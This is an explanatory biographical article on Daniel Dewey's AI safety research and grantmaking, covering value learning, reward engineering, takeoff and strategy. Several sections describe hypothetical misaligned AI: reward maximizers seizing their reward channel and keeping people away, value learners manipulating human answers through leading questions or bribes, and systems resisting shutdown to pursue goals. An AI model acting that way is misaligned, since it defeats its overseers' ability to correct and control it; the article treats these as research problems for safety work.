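# Daniel Dewey's career in AI safety research and grantmaking

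## From computer science and Google to a first paper on machine values

Daniel Dewey is a researcher and former grantmaker in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Dewey studied computer science and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a software engineer at Google. In August 2011 Dewey published "Learning What to Value", a short paper on how to give a machine goals that people would endorse. By November 2013 Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre at Oxford University. The author note to an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark lists the full title as Alexander Tamas Research Fellow on Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI. Dewey then went to Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaking organisation. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) spoke as its program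 officer in charge of that subject. By 2021 Dewey was working independently on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their operators intend.

### Early jobs

The fullest account of Dewey's early career is his speaker biography for a talk at TEDxVienna, a local conference on the TED model. The Future of Humanity Institute announced the talk for Saturday 2 November, which makes the year 2013. Besides Carnegie Mellon and Google, the biography lists research at Intel Research Pittsburgh. It doesn't give dates for any of these or explain why Dewey moved between them.

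*Generalizing metamodules to simplify planning in modular robotic systems* (Dewey, Ashley-Rollman and colleagues, 2008) has as its first author a Daniel J. Dewey of Carnegie Mellon, with co-authors from Intel Research Pittsburgh. Both institutions match, so this is almost certainly the same person. The paper is about robots that consist of many small units and change shape by moving them around. A single unit usually cannot move freely in every direction, so engineers group units into larger pieces, called metamodules, and plan with those instead. The subject has no apparent connection to machine values. Dewey's job at Google is undated, but it had ended by the time of the Vienna biography.

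Dewey also became a research associate of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that worked on making future superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in most domains) safe. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) announced the new name that January, to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired the institute's annual conference. According to *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, associates were not salaried staff, though the institute might, for example, pay for their travel to conferences where they presented relevant work. The date Dewey's tie to the institute began is not on record, but readers who discussed a draft of "Learning What to Value" in April 2011 already thought Dewey was part of it. Years later, Dewey had to judge the institute's research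 as a grantmaker.

### Why a reward is the wrong goal

Dewey's reason for asking what a machine values goes back to a 1965 argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a more capable successor, the successor could do the same, and intelligence would increase very quickly. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Dewey argued that if one happened, the fate of human values would depend on the goals of the resulting machines.

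A common way to give a machine a goal is reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward and acts to maximize it. Dewey considered an alternative, a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome or history a number for how good it is. An agent receives reward as a signal from outside, whereas it calculates utility itself from the future it predicts. In a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a machine feeds anyone who enters it the most pleasant delusions while making them useless to the world outside. An agent that maximizes reward would enter the machine, but one whose utility function concerns the world outside would not, because it can foresee that nothing it values would get done.

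To make the argument exact, Dewey started from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but it lets a theorist ask what a learner of unlimited ability would do. In slightly simplified notation, such an agent follows this rule:

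Choose a to maximize Σₕ P(h | g, a) × R(h)

Here a is the action under consideration, and g is the history so far (the agent's past actions and observations, in order). A complete history h continues g up to some final time step, and Σₕ is the sum over all such histories. P(h | g, a) is the probability of h, given g and the choice of a. R(h) is the total reward the agent receives in h from now to the end.

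Suppose the operators want an agent to play good chess, so they press a button that sends it a reward each time it wins. R(h) adds up these rewards and has no term for chess itself. A weak agent can get rewards only by winning, so it learns to play well and the setup seems to work. A far more capable agent can predict how a win leads to a reward, through a person's judgement, a button and a wire, and it can also predict histories in which it controls the button itself. R(h) is higher in those histories because lost games don't interrupt the rewards. The agent would then also have reason to keep people away from the button, because anyone who took it back would lower R(h).

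Researchers call this wireheading. The writer Tim Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, traces the term to experiments on rodents with electrodes connected to their brains. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) concluded that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is reward, and that because people have other goals, very capable agents of this kind will often work against us. Engineers can try to make the reward coincide with the intended task, an approach Dewey took up later in an Oxford paper on reward engineering, but the agent's goal is still reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey's paper on this danger, along with one that Ring and Orseau published in the same year. It also suggests that a reinforcement learner with no model of itself may never become superintelligent, because it cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

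### A fixed utility function

Dewey's first repair swaps the reward for a utility function U over complete histories:

Choose a to maximize Σₕ P(h | g, a) × U(h)

Dewey left the rest of the agent unchanged and called it an observation-utility maximizer, or O-maximizer. If its utility function U counts chess wins, the agent gains nothing by rewriting U to return enormous numbers. It evaluates that plan with its current U, which gives a low score to a future with few chess wins.

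The draft drew objections within days. Tyler (2011) recommended the paper in a newsgroup thread named after it, *Learning What to Value*, as one of the most important pieces on machine intelligence Tyler had recently come across. Curt Welch, another participant, replied that the distinction disappears once somebody builds the machine. Welch argued that some hardware must calculate U, other hardware must choose actions that increase the result, and a clever enough agent will discover that it can tamper with the calculation. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, made a similar point formally, arguing that the two agents behave identically if the reward at the last time step equals the expected utility and every earlier reward is zero.

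Dewey answered both in an online discussion of the draft. In reply to Hibbard, Dewey argued that rewards in this framework are observations that come from the environment, so an agent whose rewards are set equal to a formula is not a reward maximizer. Dewey replied to Welch that an O-maximizer uses its current utility function to rank futures and does not act to make its calculator return a high number. Dewey has the stronger argument on the definitions. Welch's point is still a concern for engineering, because a team could try to build an O-maximizer and mistakenly build an agent that acts to raise its calculator's output.

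Another reader found a problem that Dewey's answer does not solve. U takes the agent's observations as its input, so an agent might put a video screen in front of its cameras and show itself whatever scores highest. A carefully written U could give low scores to histories in which the agent sets up such a screen, but someone would have to write that U and foresee every other trick.

Tyler also laid claim to the idea. On LessWrong, an online forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote, Tyler said that with O-maximizers Dewey was doing "the exact same thing" as an earlier analysis on Tyler's own website. The newsgroup posts, signed with Tyler's name, link to an analysis of the same kind, in which Tyler had concluded that such systems would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care. Tyler did not claim the last of Dewey's designs, and said that it went beyond that earlier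 work.

### The value learner

That last design, which Dewey named the value learner, deals with the trouble of writing U by hand. Its designers do not have to know the right utility function. They supply a pool of candidates and a way to tell from experience which candidate is likely to be right:

Choose a to maximize Σₕ P₁(h | g, a) × ( Σᵤ P₂(U | h) × U(h) )

P₁ predicts histories, as P did before. The inner sum, Σᵤ, runs over every candidate U in the pool. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. So the agent scores each possible future under every candidate and weights each score by how likely that candidate is to be correct.

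In a simple example, an agent has two candidate utility functions, U₁ with probability 0.8 and U₂ with probability 0.2, and each action leads to one certain history and teaches the agent nothing about values. Action A scores 10 under U₁ and −100 under U₂. Action B scores 5 under both.

A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = 8 − 20 = −12

B: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5

The value learner picks B. An agent that adopted the most likely candidate would pick A and run a one-in-five risk of disaster. The value learner would pick A only if the probability of U₁ were above about 0.955.

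The agent does better if it can ask first, with no loss of score and an answer that settles the matter. If it hears U₁, it will do A and score 10; if it hears U₂, it will do B and score 5. The expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so asking beats doing B straight away. Nobody had to program the agent to value questions. Asking raises its expected score because P₂ depends on the whole of h, including answers the agent has yet to hear. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later commentary, illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone behaves sensibly only if it evaluates an action by the utility function it will have after that action. The commentary also argues that such an agent cannot wirehead in the traditional sense, because P₂ fixes in advance which actions and observations may change its values. That is true in this limited sense, but the protection depends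 entirely on P₂.

Dewey did not say where P₂ or the pool of candidates comes from. The paper claims only that a value learner can learn and maximize any unknown utility function if its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. One reader of a revised draft complained that proposals of this sort can always hide their problems in parts "to be filled in later", and counted two unspecified probability functions here. The complaint is fair, although P₁ is at least a familiar type of prediction problem, which experience can correct. But a machine can't learn from observation that cruelty is bad unless someone has already specified how facts about the world bear on facts about value.

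Researchers have since tried to fill the gap. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behavior, which provides evidence that P₂ can use. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function rather than as the goal itself. Neither approach comes with an agreed definition of human values, so a designer still has to decide what the agent should be learning from the evidence.

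Dewey presented the paper in August 2011 at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, during the fourth conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Schmidhuber and Thórisson (2011), who edited the proceedings, counted 103 submissions, with 28 accepted as full papers and 26 as short ones. Dewey's paper ran to six pages after heavy cuts. By Dewey's account, most people there understood the basic argument that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly, but almost nobody thought the problem was urgent or solvable. Some said they only wanted to solve the riddle of intelligence and did not care what AGIs did. Others asked why anyone would want to control one. A third reply was that their system had many reward signals, such as hunger and boredom, but this does not help because an agent can seize control of several signals as well as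 one.

The paper fared better among people who already worried about AI risk. LessWrong's *Value Learning* credits Dewey with suggesting the approach. *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, called the paper "the main thing written on" the approach in AI safety.

### Armstrong's objection

An agent that learns its values by asking people can also influence their answers. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, worked out when it would have reason to do so. He imagines an agent that considers two views of what is good equally likely: baking cakes or causing deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask a person which view is correct.

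The result depends on which values the agent uses to judge its future. If it uses its present, evenly split values, it gives half weight to each possible result of asking, which is either baking one cake or causing three deaths. Asking therefore scores 1: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3). Not asking leads it to cause three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it does not ask. An agent that uses the values it will hold after the answer scores asking at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. Dewey's rule, as written above, takes this better approach because P₂ depends on the whole history. Armstrong's criticism of Dewey's formulation is narrower: it fails to distinguish between worlds that differ in ways the agent cannot observe.

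The better rule also fails in a harder version of the problem. Suppose the agent can work out beforehand that the person will say "cake" if asked. Asking is now worth 1, because the agent will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easy option, it would scheme to get the question answered, and would give up some utility to do so. A real system could choose whom to ask, catch people when they are tired, ask leading questions, offer bribes, or take over the channel and answer the question itself.

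The problem with the agent's beliefs here is that it knows what the answer will be but has not changed its mind. Armstrong therefore adds a condition called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the probability that the agent expects to give to any utility function. An answer can still raise or lower that probability, but the agent must not be able to tell in advance which it will do. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must value cake already, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

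Even this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, does not yet know which it can make more of, and expects to hear that "the moral value is the hard one". Cake and death are symmetrical, so the condition holds. Yet hearing the sentence would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not hear it. Armstrong's final version requires the condition to hold given any fact, which removes the agent's motive to steer its own learning. Armstrong concedes that nobody knew how to build such an agent, and that the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

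So Armstrong also offers a cruder method, which drops probabilities over utility functions altogether. The agent maximizes one utility function u until a signal tells it to switch to another, v. At the switch its score becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

where E stands for the expected value. The second term takes away whatever the agent expects to gain under v, and the third pays it what it would have expected had it kept u. It thus has no reason either to block the switch or to hurry it along. The price is some odd behaviour. The agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now, and it has no motive to keep the switching mechanism in working order. Dewey was among those whom Armstrong thanked for comments on the paper.

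Armstrong and several co-authors returned to this difficulty in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, a paper for the 2020 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence. *Learning and manipulating learning*, the post that introduced the paper, explains that an agent can still find ways to manipulate the learning process even if it starts with a prior probability for each set of preferences and updates those probabilities on evidence, much as Dewey had proposed. The post attributes part of the problem to the step Dewey had left open, the rule that connects facts about the world with facts about preferences.

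## Research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group that studied humanity's long-term future and the risks that could end it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. AI was not its main subject at first. FHI researcher Anders Sandberg recounts in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile, FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012. A study group discussed Bostrom's drafts and also produced research papers. The philosopher Steve Petersen notes in *Machines learning values* (2020) that *Superintelligence* includes an adaptation of Dewey's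 value learner.

Dewey's first post was in the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011. The programme's best-known result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Dewey later moved to the Alexander Tamas fellowship, but the date is not on record.

Dewey also spoke to the public early on, including in a TEDxVienna talk on the long-term future of AI. Writers on AI risk often compare people to ants, and Petersen traces the comparison at least as far back as Dewey's remarks in a 2013 article by the journalist Ross Andersen. Builders who clear a site give no thought to the ant colonies on it, and a superintelligence pursuing its own large project might treat people the same way. The comparison explains how a machine could do great harm without malice, but it assumes an enormous gap in ability and a machine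 whose goals leave people out. Dewey's research at FHI dealt with how those conditions might arise and what people could do about them.

### The reward engineering principle

In a 2011 paper, Dewey had argued that reward is the wrong goal for a very capable agent. Engineers kept using rewards, and in 2014 Dewey turned to the problem of designing them. "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle" appeared at a symposium at Stanford University that March. AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, published the proceedings as *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement* (2014). Dewey's principle is that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the behaviour people want becomes both more important and more difficult.

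Designing the reward becomes more important as a system acts in more settings with less supervision, because the system can do more damage if its reward favours the wrong behaviour. The task also becomes more difficult, since the designer has to foresee more situations and the system has more ways to earn reward that nobody considered. Earlier researchers could mostly take the reward as given and study how efficiently an agent pursued it, but Dewey argued that their successors could not.

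A simulated walking robot is an easy case. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a standard version in which the designer adds up three terms:

reward = survival bonus + forward movement − cost of control

Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each moment it stays upright, and walking earns another 0.5 but loses 0.6 for effort. Walking scores 0.9 and standing still scores 1, so the robot learns to stand still. The designer sees this at once and changes the numbers. An AI system that runs a company's accounts is much harder to reward, because nobody can list everything that counts as doing the job well, and the people who grade the system may see only the reports it gives them. Dewey returned to this second problem in 2021.

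The 2025 survey supports the first part of this account. It describes hand-made rewards as expensive and dangerous to design, and warns that a poor one can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. This confirms that the problem is real and still open. However, the survey does not measure whether the problem grows with generality, as Dewey's principle predicts, and the principle does not specify how quickly the difficulty should rise.

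*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, cites both this paper and "Learning What to Value". The name "reward engineering" also caught on. An article on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, borrowed it from Dewey for methods that replace a hard-to-optimize objective with a more convenient one that is itself defined by a machine learning system. Later researchers on the problem often assume a trusted evaluator, usually a person with some tools, and study how to turn that evaluator's judgement into a reward. The evaluator can score the agent's behaviour directly. The agent can also imitate the evaluator and earn reward when a second model can't tell its behaviour from the evaluator's, or it can learn the evaluator's goals by inverse reinforcement learning. All of these methods depend on how good the evaluator is.

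Some critics doubted that anyone could build the agents Dewey was worried about. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* argues that a single reward cannot realistically govern a whole general intelligence, because there are so many possible plans, some spanning years, that good ones are almost impossible to find. This is a reasonable objection to an agent that learns everything from one reward. It is weaker against current practice, in which developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and then shape its behavior with reinforcement learning. Such a model already has broad abilities before reinforcement learning begins, and somebody still has to design the reward. A much later post, *We need a field of reward function design*, suggests that Dewey's topic had not yet become a research field.

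### A pathway to an accident

Two months after the symposium, Dewey described four steps by which an AI catastrophe might happen by accident, in a slide presentation titled *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014). Suppose, for example, that a company asks a very capable system to raise a factory's output as far as possible.

1. *Powerful inference and planning.* The system can predict the effects of its actions and find plans that no person would think of.
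2. *Accidental misuse.* The company means no harm. It has simply given the system a task without understanding which plans would count as success.
3. *Convergent instrumental goals.* These are intermediate aims that help with almost any task. The system can make more goods if it improves itself, acquires resources and stays in operation, so it does all three, although nobody asked it to.
4. *Global side effects.* The system's infrastructure spreads, and it neutralizes threats to its plan. Those threats could include the people who want to switch it off.

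Dewey added that if many people use such systems many times, an accident of this kind becomes likely even if each use is fairly safe. The third step matters most to the argument because it turns an ordinary mistake into a worldwide one. It assumes that the system is an agent with an open-ended task, since a program that answers one question and stops has far less use for resources or self-preservation. Dewey treated this as a matter for research, asking how such goals arise and whether designers could avoid them or keep their effects local.

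The slides then compare two ways to respond. The first is to work out a complete solution in advance, such as safety engineering that makes misuse rare enough, or regulation that centralizes or controls some kinds of AI. Dewey also listed more radical possibilities, such as extensive surveillance or a deliberate intelligence explosion under humane values. Dewey thought a complete plan was probably too hard because people in 2014 did not know enough. The second is to put future decision-makers in a better position by improving their understanding of the risks, their ability to coordinate, and their technical knowledge of safety.

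Dewey took the history of climate science as a model. It suggested that research can be valuable without proposing a solution, that simple models stay useful for a long time, and that academics working on a problem part-time can contribute a great deal while a field is young. He noted that the process may take tens to hundreds of years. The comparison is weakest here, because climate scientists could watch the problem develop as they studied it. If an intelligence explosion is fast, as Dewey assumed, nearly all the useful work has to happen before it starts.

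### Four ways to end the risk

Dewey's most ambitious paper from Oxford asks how the danger could end for good. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), Dewey starts from the idea that each AI project may carry some chance of causing a fast takeoff that destroys humanity. Humanity's chance of survival then falls exponentially with the number of projects. If every project carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n of them is

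(1 − p)ⁿ

If each project has a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival is about 37% after 100 projects and 13% after 200. Making each project somewhat safer only delays catastrophe, so something has to end the period of risk.

The formula assumes that the risk per project never falls below some fixed level, but it might if people learn from each project. Suppose the first project carries a risk of 10% and every later one carries half the risk of the one before. The chance of surviving all of them is then about 81%, however many there are. Gradual improvement could therefore end the period of risk without a single decisive step, but only if it is quick and reaches every project, including the careless ones.

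Dewey set three requirements for any strategy. It has to work even if a government nationalizes, regulates or forbids a project. It has to allow for the extra work, beyond building the AI, of solving the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent system from doing harm. And it has to cope with projects that cannot or will not do that extra work. Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly succeed.

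**International coordination.** States could agree to restrict dangerous AI development, or to pursue it only in a joint project. They would need ways to detect cheating and reasons to keep to the agreement for a very long time. The main weakness is that a state can't credibly promise to give up AI's military advantages while its rivals might break the same promise (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025). A single worldwide project would remove the competition, but the same paper warns that so much concentrated power could be worse than the problem it solves.

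A **sovereign AI** could act on its own authority to prevent any dangerous takeoff. It would not need a treaty, and it could in principle stop projects that refuse to cooperate. However, its makers would have to solve the control problem almost completely before switching it on, because it would be the most powerful actor in the world and people might have no way to correct a flaw in its values.

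In an **AI-empowered project**, people would stay in charge and use advanced AI as a tool to find and stop dangerous projects. This plan depends less on the AI's values, but it still requires the AI to obey its operators, and the operators to have a large lead over everyone else and use their power well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether the AI would obey, arguing that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a plan to dominate the world with their help may be fundamentally flawed. Rival states would also have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or a strike on its data centres.

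**Another decisive technological advantage**, from something other than advanced AI, could give one group enough power to stop dangerous projects. A serious difficulty is that this technology would have to arrive before advanced AI. One candidate is whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, thought it highly likely that research towards emulation would produce brain-inspired AI along the way, in which case the strategy would create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

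In a 2015 online question-and-answer session, *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, a reader asked about Dewey's paper, and Soares replied that he mostly agreed with it. Elsewhere in the session, he said he saw only two routes to a good outcome: an AI with the right goals that is strong enough to prevent other intelligence explosions, or global coordination on a very large scale. He thought both looked hard and the first slightly more promising, but he also called policy work and international coordination the most neglected part of the problem. Another participant, giving an impression of the typical view at FHI, reported no strong favourite and a preference for keeping every option open.

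That caution seems right. Nobody can safely rely on the two strategies that use powerful AI until the control problem is solved, while coordination requires states to give up something they badly want. But coordination, unlike the other strategies, still helps if it only partly succeeds. An agreement that delays dangerous projects by ten years gives researchers ten more years, whereas a sovereign AI with nearly the right values could be a disaster.

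### Would takeoff be fast?

The slides and the strategies chapter both treat a fast takeoff as a possibility worth planning for. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the usual distinction between a slow takeoff, in which AI needs years to go from below human level to far above it, and a fast one, in which it needs months or even minutes.

The best-known case against a fast takeoff comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build slightly worse versions of any revolutionary AI first, and these will already transform the economy and military power. The most capable system will then enter a world full of systems nearly as good. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very quick by ordinary standards. He expects world output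 to double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

Defenders of fast takeoff reply that a smooth series of inventions can have sudden effects. An hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical, but it was much less useful than a critical pile, and there had been no nuclear power industry running on slightly worse piles. Soares gave a different argument. He expected that he would become superintelligent fairly quickly if he could read his own source code, buy faster thinking and make many copies of himself. A shortage of hardware could prevent this, but he didn't think hardware was the bottleneck.

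The disagreement depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose an AI system takes two years to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total time for any number of generations is then less than

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If each generation instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the easy discoveries have run out, progress slows and there is no explosion. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* accepts that such diminishing returns might rule out a fast takeoff, but concludes that counting on them would not be prudent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI that can replace human researchers could compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months.

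Christiano's argument is the stronger one for the years before AI can do research by itself. Useful but limited systems have already spread widely, as he predicted, and this gives governments and companies time to react. His argument is less reassuring about the period after that, because AI could progress gradually until research is automated and then change very rapidly.

Other critics doubt that superintelligence will arrive at all. In his introduction to *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which contains Dewey's chapter, Müller (2016) notes that the next chapter, by Mark Bishop, takes the opposite side. Bishop argues that machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, and that people should worry about known dangers such as military AI. Soares replied to this argument in his question-and-answer session that the chess computer Deep Blue was not conscious, and that a system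 that is good at achieving goals may not need to be. Müller thought both sides could be wrong and raised a more awkward problem for Dewey. Most proposals assume that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, and Müller questioned whether rigorous work on such systems was possible yet, because so little was known about them.

If takeoff is slow, one project is unlikely to get far enough ahead to control the rest, which weakens all of Dewey's four strategies except coordination. States, however, get warnings and time to negotiate. The reward engineering principle is unaffected because it concerns how general and autonomous systems are, not how quickly they became so.

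### From three research areas to an open letter

In October 2015 the Global Priorities Project published *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, in which Dewey divided the subject into technical foresight, strategy and system design.

Technical foresight means working out what superintelligent systems could be like and which risks and benefits would follow. The 2014 slides contain many such questions, including how much inference and planning a given amount of computing power allows and which resources would limit an intelligence explosion. Strategy is the study of how society should respond, and it includes the chapter on fast takeoff. System design is the precise specification and construction of reliable systems that share human values. It includes reward engineering and value learning.

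*The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reprinted part of the piece for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In that excerpt, Dewey judged that superintelligence was at least a few decades away, but thought the problem was already worth studying. Many researchers now expect it sooner. Dewey also set aside the danger that oppressive governments might use superintelligent systems for violence, which he considered fairly separate from the control problem. That separation divides up research neatly, but it fits poorly with the strategies chapter, because an AI-empowered project would give a few people extraordinary power and its safety would depend on them as well as on the machine.

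Dewey's work with FLI reached a much larger audience. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave examples of research that could make AI more useful and less dangerous. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The article has a short-term part and a long-term part. The first begins with the economic effects of AI, such as unemployment and inequality, and goes on to law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars and the use of autonomous weapons. It then turns to computer science, under four headings:

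- *Verification* checks that a system meets its specification.
- *Validity* asks whether the specification is the right one, since a system can follow every rule it has and still cause harm that the rules fail to mention.
- *Security* protects the system from attack.
- *Control* lets people correct the system after it has started to operate.

The long-term part applies the same four headings to far more capable systems. This part presents superintelligence as an extension of problems that engineers already recognized, which made the subject easier to raise with them. Many remained wary. Müller cites a statement from that period by the current and past presidents of AAAI, who called AI doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction than to fact but also invited colleagues to help study the risks.

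FLI released an open letter in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico in which FHI took part. The letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and pointed to the research priorities document for examples. Thousands of people signed it, including many AI researchers. They could sign without believing in a fast takeoff, or even in superintelligence, because much of the document concerned jobs, law and ordinary software safety. The signatures therefore show wide support for safety research, but not wide belief in the intelligence explosion, the idea that had drawn Dewey to the subject.

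## Program officer at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made grants mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director in Dewey's time, told Patel in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* that it grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded. Two Open Philanthropy representatives attended the Puerto Rico conference that led to the 2015 open letter, and the organization then recommended about $1.2 million for FLI's research grants.

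That September, Karnofsky (2015) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that AI risk was changing so fast that it might need a full-time specialist, and that a contractor had started to investigate it. The contractor was Dewey. He had become a full-time program officer by April 2016, according to Karnofsky (2016) in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, but the exact date is not on record. Karnofsky thought the subject needed more time than one specialist had, so he and Nick Beckstead, another program officer, also spent much of their year on it. They shared the large decisions. Beckstead led the investigation of MIRI, Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board, and Dewey ran a fellowship for PhD students.

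### The strategy in 2017

In a 2017 talk, Dewey explained the purpose of the funding, starting from transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI whose effect on the world matches or exceeds that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. Such AI might automate scientific research, do roughly anything a person can do, or run whole companies and parts of government. Dewey compared it to the new energy sources of the Industrial Revolution. Most human activity came to depend on those sources, and people might likewise come to exert most of their influence on the world through AI systems.

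Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, based on conversations with AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had spoken of "20 years" in 2016, and Dewey named the year so that the deadline would not keep moving. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the forecast "felt very bold at the time", but they think some of the funder's early views now look accurate or even conservative. A 10% forecast is hard to prove wrong, because it leaves a 90% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by then, but this one did affect the grants. Dewey thought Open Philanthropy could make the biggest difference if AI came early, so a major test for any project was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years.

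Dewey divided the dangers into strategic risks and misalignment risks. Strategic risks come from how powerful governments and companies react to the prospect of transformative AI. They might start a conflict to prevent a rival from getting ahead, use the technology for their own benefit at everyone else's expense, or race each other and spend less on safety. Misalignment risks come from AI systems that do not reliably pursue what their operators intend. Dewey's example was a picture of a panda that someone had altered to make an image classifier mislabel it. The designers wanted the classifier to label pictures as people do, but no person would have made that mistake.

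Two research topics had priority, reward learning and reliability. In reward learning, which develops the idea behind Dewey's value learner, a system works out its task by interacting with people and acts cautiously while it is unsure. A reliable system still behaves as intended in situations unlike those in its training. Dewey was especially hopeful about joint work by the AI labs OpenAI and DeepMind, in which people rated a system's behaviour and the system learned from the ratings. Developers later trained chatbots in much the same way.

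Researchers disagreed widely about how hard alignment would be. Some told Open Philanthropy that engineers would solve it in the course of making AI useful, and others said that nobody knew how to begin. Dewey's answer was field building, which means funding people, students, workshops and institutions to make a research field larger and better. If transformative AI came as a surprise, he wanted there to be experts who had already spent years on the problem and criticized each other's work. If alignment turned out to be easy, little would be lost. The plan continued the advice in his 2014 slides to put future decision-makers in a better position, and Open Philanthropy could now fund that work.

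Field building also gave the funder something to measure. A funder can't test which grants improved the long-term future, but it can count researchers and judge their work. This evidence is useful but limited, since a field can grow without making AI safer. Dewey acknowledged that growth might be the wrong strategy.

The plan was clearest for misalignment, because machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. But those people lacked a way to start, because professors need interested students, students need supervisors, and both need workshops where they can meet. For strategic risks, Dewey admitted, "we're not really sure how to build this field". The work called for knowledge of geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and no academic discipline taught all three. Grants in this area were scattered and experimental. For one, which Dewey investigated, Open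 Philanthropy gave $100,000 over two years to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. Dewey wanted full-time experts because governments and companies would otherwise make up their plans in a panic at the last minute.

An audience member asked whether anyone could slow AI down until this work had matured. Dewey doubted it, because there was too much money and pressure behind AI, and slowing it would take a concerted effort by a much larger community. He also thought it might not help, since much safety research needs capable systems to study.

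### The main grants

Stuart Russell, Dewey's co-author on the research priorities article, received the first of the large academic grants. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The centre's possible research topics included inferring human values from text and video. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would bring in new researchers and make safety a normal part of AI research. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. In January 2021 the centre received a larger renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

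The Montreal grant was smaller because the researchers could not use more. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said his group could productively spend $400,000 a year on safety, and Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the group that amount each year for four years. Another $800,000 went to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University, for a total of $2.4 million. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubts about Bengio's research plan. It made the grant anyway because many of the best young researchers passed through his laboratory, and it let him choose the projects.

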